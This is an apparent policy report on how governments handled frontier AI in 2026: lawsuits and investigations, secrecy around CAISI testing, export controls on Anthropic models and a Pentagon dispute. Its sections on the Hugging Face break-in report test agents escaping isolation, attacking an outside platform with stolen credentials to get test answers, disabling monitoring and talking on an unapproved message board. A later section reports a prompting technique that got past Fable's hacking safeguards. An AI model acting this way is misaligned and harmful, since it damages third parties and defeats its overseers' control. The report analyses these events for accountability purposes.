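The escapes of 2026 led the FTC to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation became public on September 30, one day after AI leaders signed the voluntary accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On October 14, the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. A source told Curi (2026, *Scoop*) that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later.

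The requests for marketing material make sense. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing many of these models before release, so the models themselves may not have injured any customers, but some customers read the companies' statements about safety.

FTC chairman Ferguson canceled an AI order in December and, enforcing the same statute, was demanding documents from the leading AI companies by the following October. The FTC's mandate therefore explains little about how it treats AI, while the incidents and the administration's changing attitude explain more. Ferguson also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, and Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. It would be hard to call this investigation independent of the White House, although that doesn't mean it will be lenient.

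### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Agents running on those models got out. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

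The direct damage was limited. The agents got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other models, datasets or applications. It concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored it. Under either explanation, the incident was a case of misalignment. METR also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

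Within two weeks of the announcement, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in and warned that it might have violated consumer-protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business that develops the models, in San Francisco Superior Court.

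The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws on its first page. The Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, section 17200 onward) forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1872, allows public officials to end a public nuisance. A nuisance is public when it interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, as when a factory pollutes a river.

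Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. He alleges that the company knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively to complete a task, removed their safeguards for testing, and put them in an environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, he says, it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, while assuring the public that it tested such models under strict control. Bonta adds that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

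He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, end the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly, and surrender its profits from the practices. He also wants each defendant to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted eighty incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 altogether, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted every customer misled by a false assurance, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion.

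OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

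Pusateri is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed four tests in which its own models broke into outside systems. That disclosure doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI made specific promises and broke them, though it may make the lawsuit look unfair.

OpenAI has a better reply to the complaint about missing safeguards, because to measure how well a model can hack, testers have to remove the filters that stop it from hacking, as UK AISI also did. Bonta's case is stronger on the isolation and monitoring that should have made such a test safe.

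### Misalignment as a broken promise

Bonta's complaint concentrates on what OpenAI knew, what it said and how it ran the test. He doesn't need to know why the agents attacked Hugging Face, as a researcher would. The complaint dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies". At a press conference, he rejected the idea that people could "pass off the blame to machines", according to Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

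This makes the case much easier to try because a judge can compare a company's statements with its records, whereas scientists still argue about what drives a model's behavior. It also avoids the dispute over whether the EU AI Act's exemption for research and testing covers such incidents, because neither California law depends on whether a company has put the model on the market.

But the remedy depends on the argument. If the failure was poor containment, a court would naturally order better containment, and OpenAI could comply fully while its models remained just as inclined to break out. A company that had promised nothing would also be harder to sue for deception, so developers may respond to these cases by writing more cautious statements about safety. Foreseeability helps Bonta here because there were warning signs, but it would help less with a model that behaved well in every test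 and then did something nobody had expected.

The nuisance claim is also difficult, because a public nuisance has to affect many people and the only known victim of the July attack was one company. Bonta responds that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. The court would have to accept that a risk of future attacks already interferes with the public's rights.

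### What a court could make public

The lawsuit has already revealed the gap between 27 incidents and more than 80. If it goes ahead, Bonta's lawyers can demand internal messages and test logs and question employees under oath. They could then learn who saw the early warnings and whether anybody proposed stopping the test. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the company to hand over more.

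An intelligence agency reviewing the same incident in secret might understand it better. Its staff could rerun the attack and compare it with what foreign hackers do. But people without clearances, including most misalignment researchers, would not see the results, and neither would Hugging Face's customers.

Court cases also make only some information public. California judges need a strong reason to seal a document filed with the court, but the two sides can exchange thousands of pages before trial that never become public. A settlement could also end the case before trial. AI companies also go to court to protect their secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued Bonta in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General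 Over Training Data Law* (2025).

Lawsuits can also discourage openness. Much of what the public knows about the break-in came from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR before any official published anything. As Boone reports, Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its report that agents had disabled monitoring. Other developers may decide to publish less. American aviation law addresses a similar problem by barring the national accident investigators' reports from lawsuits for damages. California has no such separation for AI, so an admission that helps researchers can also be used to prosecute the developer.

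### Quick to start, slow to finish

State attorneys general began work within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and Bonta sued within four months, while the Super Intelligence Force was still writing its report. But a lawsuit can take years to finish. Santa Clara County sued manufacturers of lead paint in 2000, in a case that eventually relied on a public nuisance claim, and the companies settled in 2019. A court can issue a temporary order much sooner if the danger is pressing, but it would have to be confident about the facts before it had heard all the evidence.

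The states are also more independent of the White House than the FTC is. Voters elect most attorneys general, and attorneys general from both parties have pursued OpenAI. At least eight states had already sued the company over harm to ChatGPT's users when Bonta filed his case. But elections also give attorneys general a reason to choose famous defendants, so lesser-known developers with worse safeguards may get less attention.

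Acting afterward is tolerable for most consumer harms, because a customer can get a refund and a fine may deter the next company. Refunds and fines don't help much if an escaped agent shuts down a hospital network, and in a severe case of loss of control, a court's order might be impossible to carry out. The Hugging Face incident, which involved five datasets, was a warning that did comparatively little harm, and Bonta is using it to seek changes before a worse incident.

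Expertise may be the harder problem. Lawyers can establish that OpenAI broke a promise, but an order to contain its agents would have to define adequate containment, and the standards are still developing. Each side can hire expert witnesses, and a judge can appoint an independent monitor to check compliance. But few people have the skills to be a monitor, and many of them work for AI companies or for evaluators that depend on those companies for access.

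## How does the responsible agency affect who may test a model and who sees the results?

Government testers in the United States and Britain depend on AI companies for access to models, much like private evaluators. In the European Union and China, officials can use the law to get access. The type of agency has little to do with this difference, but it has more effect on what happens to the results, because secrecy laws treat intelligence services differently from other bodies.

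### Access to the model

| | Legal basis | When officials see a model | What they see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary agreements | Before release, if the developer agrees | The model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed | Reports on Chinese models; very little on American ones |
| Britain | Voluntary agreements | Before release, if the developer agrees | The model, sometimes with details of its safeguards | Research and some test results, often without model names |
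| European Union | AI Act | Documents by the time of release; tests if those are inadequate or officials suspect a serious risk | Documents, the model and, if necessary, its source code | Rules and guidance; no routine publication of tests |
| China | 2023 rules on generative AI | Before a public launch | The company's own test results, an account of its training data and a trial of the service | Names of registered services |

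On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and had since updated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

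CAISI shares the testing with other agencies. It runs TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency task force that its predecessor formed in 2024. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists the NSA among the task force's members. Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, and the agreements with companies allow for classified testing. A company that gives its model to a standards body may therefore be giving it to an intelligence agency as well. The government has not published the agreements' terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies limited this sharing.

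Legal powers don't necessarily give officials earlier access to a model. A developer in the European Union must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the AI Act's training threshold, and under the code of practice it should submit a full safety report by the time the model goes on sale. But the Commission would normally read these documents before testing the model. CAISI and UK AISI may have access to a model weeks before its release, though a developer can refuse or provide the model too late for a thorough test.

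In China the company does most of the testing. Under the national standard, it should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of answers are acceptable. The company then applies to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration, which tries out the service before registering it.

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has a right to see a company's internal records, such as logs of how a model behaved during development. These records matter most for misalignment, because a model may misbehave in one run out of thousands and an outside tester could easily miss it. The European Commission can demand documents from any developer that sells in the EU market, and a court can demand them in a lawsuit like California's.

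The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that American developers could apparently release a model over the government's objections. An earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 gave officials up to 90 days with a model. Trump cut this to 30, and nobody has said what happens if officials need longer. But refusing access could be risky for a company. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau directed Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The directive was not a punishment for refusing a test, but other developers will have noticed it.

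### Tests that need a clearance

For nuclear weapons, the choice of agency determines who can test a model. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private person works it out, so an independent evaluator who wrote an accurate answer key for a test could be committing a crime. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude in a classified setting in 2024.

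In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had built a filter to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. The filter classified about 96% of questions correctly in early tests, and Anthropic began using it on conversations with Claude. The public learned how well the filter worked, but not how much information about nuclear weapons Claude had been able to provide.

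The NSA's hacking benchmark excludes people who might have contributed. US clearances normally go only to citizens, so a foreign researcher who helped build a model may never learn how it scored. Senator Ted Budd (2026) noted in a letter to the White House that the NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, so even citizens at the company may have to wait.

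The law firm Ropes & Gray expects two further problems. A developer may not know in advance whether its model passes the threshold, because the criteria are classified. A foreign developer may also worry about giving an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, or its own government may object. CAISI would probably find it easier to get such a model, unless the other members of TRAINS also worried the developer.

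### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's story. At the time, concern was growing that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

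The center published few of its evaluations even before the June instruction. By May it had completed more than 40, some of them on models that companies had not released, but it appears to have published only five reports before the instruction. Two date from late 2024, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute, and cover Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The other three cover Chinese models, namely an early group from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. About seven in eight evaluations had therefore stayed private, or more if the 40 don't include the Chinese models.

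The pause was also limited to the center's evaluations of American models, and the center had published hardly any of those since 2024. An Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November said the center had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's list of the center's work includes assessments of three more Chinese models since June. The list also includes general guidance, such as a draft on how to run uplift studies that is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

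The most revealing of the later reports is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on July 23, 2026. The two institutes had Moonshot's new model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

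The text of the report doesn't name those American models. NIST's earlier report on Kimi K2 Thinking named GPT-5 and Opus 4 as comparisons. It also found that Kimi was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that the center had reportedly stopped publishing such findings.

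Members of both parties objected to the pause. Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on June 26. He praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open results help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. On August 13, Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain by September 1 why officials had blocked the reports. He also asked why the center had removed documents about its testing agreements. The officials did not have to answer either letter. A committee can compel an answer by subpoena, but the majority normally controls that power, and Khanna's party will not have a House majority until January.

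### What Britain and the European Union publish

UK AISI has about as little legal power as CAISI, but the public can learn much more from its work. It publishes its own research, and companies include its findings in the documents they release with new models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. UK AISI's larger staff and budget may partly explain this. CAISI has found serious flaws too. In 2025 OpenAI credited it with discovering two in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was working on. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

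A weakness of this way of publishing is that the company writes the document and can decide how to describe a bad result. UK AISI also omits model names from much of its own work, including the study in which an AI model helped beginners plan virus experiments.

Of the responsible agencies, the EU AI Office may learn the most but publish the least. Companies that sign the code of practice send it their full safety reports, but must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under the AI Act. The Commission publishes a lot about how companies should comply, which helps outsiders understand the rules but doesn't show them how a particular model performed. A formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably reveal more, as the Commission's competition cases do.

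Bodies that can demand information often have to promise more confidentiality. A company that shares a model voluntarily can negotiate over what is published, as Anthropic and OpenAI evidently have with UK AISI. But when officials use a legal power to take a company's documents, there is no such negotiation, so lawmakers usually write confidentiality protections into the law.

### Asking for the documents

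Freedom-of-information laws let people request government records that nobody has chosen to publish. The US law has nine exemptions, some of which the Office of the National Cyber Director's *Freedom of Information Act* page lists, including national security, internal deliberations and confidential business information. For AI tests, the main ones are:

- Exemption 1, for properly classified information
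- Exemption 3, for information that another statute protects
- Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information
- Exemption 5, for internal advice and deliberations

Any agency can use all four, but Exemption 3 is much more useful to an intelligence agency. A 1959 law protects information about the NSA's activities, even if it isn't classified. A similar law lets the director of national intelligence protect intelligence sources and methods. *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a Department of Justice case summary, describes how the judge treated Exemptions 1 and 3 together because both depended on whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. NIST has no comparable law for its work on AI. To withhold an unclassified test result, it would probably have to argue that the result was a company's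 confidential information or part of an unfinished decision.

Britain's freedom of information law doesn't apply to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and other public bodies can withhold information that came from GCHQ or relates to it without weighing the public interest. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so UK AISI could refuse to release much of the information about its work with the centre. The European Union's rules on access to documents make no public-interest exception when release would harm public security, but an overriding public interest can outweigh commercial interests or the need to protect an investigation.

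Within the White House, the law covers the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, but not staff whose only job is to advise and assist the president. CAISI employees who moved to either of those offices would still be subject to requests, but those who joined the chief of staff's team probably would not.

One lawsuit has tested how well the law works for AI. It concerns the voluntary testing framework that the White House finished in August 2026. An official acknowledged that the framework wasn't classified but told reporters that this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it. On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. It sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) requests the procedures around the classified benchmark and threshold, but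 not the benchmark or threshold themselves.

Other groups, including Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pressed for the same document in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government that month. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents.

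Ordinary requests may take too long to be useful. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) had a backlog of 144 requests in the spring quarter, when it received 13 new ones and processed 110. At that rate it could clear the backlog in about four months, but by then developers may have released several new models under rules that nobody outside the arrangement has seen.

### Did the security agencies cause the secrecy?

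CAISI published evaluations, then Trump gave the NSA the final decision on which models count as dangerous, and a week later news broke that CAISI had to stop publishing. The timing suggests that these events are connected. The NSA is probably also inclined toward secrecy because its staff risk prosecution for saying too much.

But the instruction to pause came from officials including Cairncross, whose office is part of the White House, and nobody has reported that the NSA asked for it. CAISI stayed in the Commerce Department throughout, so being part of a civilian department did not protect it.

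Some of the secrecy also began before the order. By May 11, three weeks before Trump signed it, the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the new testing agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department later redirected the link to CAISI's site. The framework, unlike the benchmark, is not classified, so classification can't be the reason for withholding it.

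The reason for the pause may instead be that the models had become more dangerous to describe. A detailed account of how Mythos finds flaws in software, for example, might help criminals. Gizmodo reports that the pause came amid growing concern about misuse, but also that it would last while agencies carried out the order. The increased danger fits the timing about as well as the NSA's new role does.

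If describing hacking ability were too dangerous, though, the report on Kimi K3 should have stayed secret. In it, CAISI disclosed that the model could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended company network on its own, even though the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks and Moonshot was about to let anyone download it. Businesses arguably needed the warning because Moonshot was going to release the model anyway, whereas Anthropic could still restrict or fix its own. That is a fair reason to keep quiet about an unreleased model, but it is weaker for models that American companies already sell, and it doesn't apply to measurements of Chinese censorship, which are no use to a hacker. The censorship results for Kimi K3 may be missing simply because the institutes ran only a limited set of tests on it.

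Britain provides a rough comparison. UK AISI tested many of the same models, works closely with an intelligence agency and has had "Security" in its name since 2025, but it kept publishing after Mythos appeared. The danger was the same in both countries, so it alone can't explain why their testers behaved differently.

The developer's nationality predicts what CAISI publishes better than the model's danger does. The center has continued to describe Chinese models, as the administration's AI Action Plan directs it to do where appropriate, but has said little about American ones. This pattern goes back to early 2025. Commercial confidentiality could explain it, because CAISI can download a Chinese model without making any promises to the developer. The administration may also like to show American models ahead.

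Rivalry within the government may also have contributed. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. If CAISI had kept publishing its own ratings, they could have contradicted the NSA's. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the same weeks, though not over CAISI's reports.

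Most likely, the White House ordered the pause because it saw advanced AI as a security matter, and the NSA was given a role for the same reason. If so, moving CAISI to a different civilian department would not have kept its reports public. The kind of agency matters more when somebody requests the records afterward, because the NSA has legal protections that NIST lacks.

### The case for secrecy, and the case against

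A detailed test report can help an attacker by describing a weakness in a model's safeguards that the developer hasn't fixed yet, or by showing which model is most worth stealing. There is also good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that has them can train a model to do well on the test without making it any safer. This can happen by accident if the questions are on the internet.

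Companies may also share more if the results stay secret. A developer would hesitate to give CAISI an unreleased model without safeguards if competitors could soon read about it. California's use of OpenAI's disclosures in court gives lawyers another reason to recommend silence. But UK AISI also gets early access from the leading companies and publishes some of its findings, so a company's cooperation doesn't require as much secrecy as CAISI now practices.

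The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, the NSA would pass a dangerous model by its own standard and might never find out. The order requires the director to consult other officials, which helps a little, but few of them have the staff to repeat the tests.

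An earlier case shows that outsiders can find flaws in a government standard when they are able to examine it. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. One of its four methods came from the NSA. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain numbers in that method could have kept a secret key to it. They could do this only because the standard was public, and the flaw would probably have lasted longer if it had been classified. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had built in a backdoor.

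Secrecy also hinders people trying to make models safer. OpenAI and the evaluator METR published long investigations of the Hugging Face break-in about five weeks after OpenAI announced it. Protect Democracy argues that such researchers can't know whether the government already tests for agents that escape, or whether their safeguards conflict with what it expects. Its complaint also raises the possibility of favoritism, because the government helps choose which "trusted partners" get a powerful model early, and a bank or software company that was left out can't find out why.

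Most reasons for secrecy apply to particular details, and often only for a while. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. CAISI could similarly publish its methods and overall scores some months after a model's release, leaving out the test questions and any safeguard failures the developer hadn't fixed. The arguments about attackers don't justify hiding the framework's procedures. Companies may have a claim to keep parts of their agreements confidential, but not the government's legal authority or how it chooses partners.

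### Outside assessors with clearances

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise in which outsiders would check the NSA's work without publishing it. The Defense Department would choose assessors from federally funded research and development centers, nonprofits that work mainly for the government. Possible assessors include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers already have secure buildings and staff with clearances, and AI companies don't fund them.

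The assessors would examine the models and the standards, but the government would still make the final decision. Independent assessors similarly check cloud computing services before federal officials approve them for agencies to buy. The extra step would take time, but the government has at most 30 days with a model. The federation considers this step manageable because the centers already have contracts with the Defense Department.

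Those contracts are also the plan's main weakness. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the assessors would get most of their money from the department whose work they were checking. That would make it hard for them to press a complaint about a technical error, even though they would be well placed to notice one. The NSA would find it harder to ignore their reports if they also went to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can see classified material, but the public would still be unable to check the results.

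The federation's other recommendation would help people without clearances. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organization does. The operator of a regional power grid could then see whether it qualified and ask for early access. NIST could write these criteria without revealing anything about how the NSA tests a model.

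## How does the responsible agency affect which remedies are used?

Agencies may choose remedies based on the tools they already have. An agency that licenses exports would require a license, and one that buys equipment would stop buying it. If this is right, assigning an AI risk to an agency largely determines what the government will do about the risk. Evidence against this explanation would be an agency that passed over its usual tool, or leaders who chose a remedy first and then found an agency that could apply it.

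Two cases from 2026 involving Anthropic test the explanation. In both, the US government used laws that Congress had passed mainly with foreign enemies in mind.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners securing important software.

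Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About a day later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model.

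The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. The company says the classifier does so in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos again, and on June 30 he lifted the requirement for both models. Fable was publicly available again the next day.

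Anthropic argues that the danger was small because every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, the order denied foreign hackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and three days before the order, CAISI had been told to pause its public reports.

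### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick's letter relied partly on the "deemed export" rule. If an American company shows controlled blueprints to a Chinese engineer at its office in Ohio, the law treats this as sending the blueprints to China. The Commerce Department applied similar reasoning to foreigners typing questions into Fable. The department cited a 2018 law on emerging technology and a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, although the letter also covered Canadians and Britons.

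Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts the theory, because a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and users see only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department's export bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

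The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, which does happen. But the rules on deemed exports exclude ordinary compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, so the possibility of copying alone has not been enough before. The theory is much stronger for foreign employees who handle the weights themselves.

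No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The Commerce Department could therefore use the same legal theory again.

The license requirement was meant to keep a powerful hacking tool away from foreign spies. It did nothing to stop an American criminal who knew the same technique, whereas the classifier works against both. For at least two weeks, the requirement also took Mythos away from the partners who were using it to fix software.

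### The customer that judged its supplier

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the two sides began negotiating over a new use of Claude. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

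On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that if it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. It was the first for an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

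A supply-chain risk, in this sense, is the danger that someone will tamper with a product before or after the government buys it. In 2010, Congress gave the defense secretary the power to exclude suppliers that pose this risk, because it was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Giving this power to the buyer makes some sense, because the buyer knows which systems matter most and can act before a sabotaged part is installed.

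The danger is that a buyer will use it to win an argument about a contract. The department's own rules guard against this by requiring a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, who doesn't negotiate such contracts. But the assessment of Anthropic came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating with the company at the time. Michael said his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers because of its expertise and reorganizations in 2025. He signed a four-page memo on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4 he emailed Anthropic about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here."

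These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In that order, issued on August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it, broken its own rules and misread the 2010 law. That law addresses the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and Lin read it as covering covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

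The department had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, from 2018, which companies challenge in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25, two of three judges there upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once, and that a dispute during a military operation had left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. They also found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of its opinions.

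The wording of the laws explains some of the difference. The 2018 law covers tampering by "any person", so the department didn't have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the judges also read the facts differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the department has it, and that the department tests each model before using it. The appeals court was more concerned with what Anthropic builds into a model before the department gets it.

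A commander needs to know what a model will refuse to do, but it is hard to see a restriction as tampering when the supplier has announced it and the buyer can test for it. In the memo, Michael also warned of "drift" and hidden biases, which are close to misalignment. Excluding one company does not address these problems in the models that the department buys from others.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department has lost under the 2010 law but can still exclude Claude under the 2018 law.

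### Did officials use the tools they had?

In both cases officials used powers they already had, so the explanation passes the simplest test. But the details fit it less well.

The Treasury secretary heard about Amazon's findings, and the Treasury has a powerful tool in economic sanctions, but the remedy came from the Commerce Department. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers sanctions an even weaker legal basis than export controls, partly because the law behind them protects the exchange of "informational materials". The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the letter Lutnick sent, which lets the export bureau impose a license requirement on a single company without warning. Officials probably wanted to restrict the models quickly and chose the department whose law came closest to allowing it.

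When the Defense Department objected to Anthropic's terms, it turned to a rarely used law instead of ordinary purchasing procedures, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Those procedures would have ended the contract, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company. But they would not have branded Anthropic a security risk or kept it out of other contractors' military work.

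Existing law therefore limited what each department could do, but each department's leaders decided which power to use and how broadly to interpret it. Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, Lutnick used a different law to require licenses for two models.

Rasser blames this on a lack of proportionate remedies, which leaves the government with "blunt tools" such as emergency export controls and private pressure. The Commerce Department had one office that could test Fable's safeguards and another that could cut off its foreign users, but neither could order Anthropic to fix a particular weakness within a week. Such an order would probably have been enough in June. It would not have helped in the Pentagon's dispute, where Hegseth already had a mild remedy and chose not to use it.

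### Remedies from other kinds of body

The table compares these two measures with remedies that other bodies use or plan to use.

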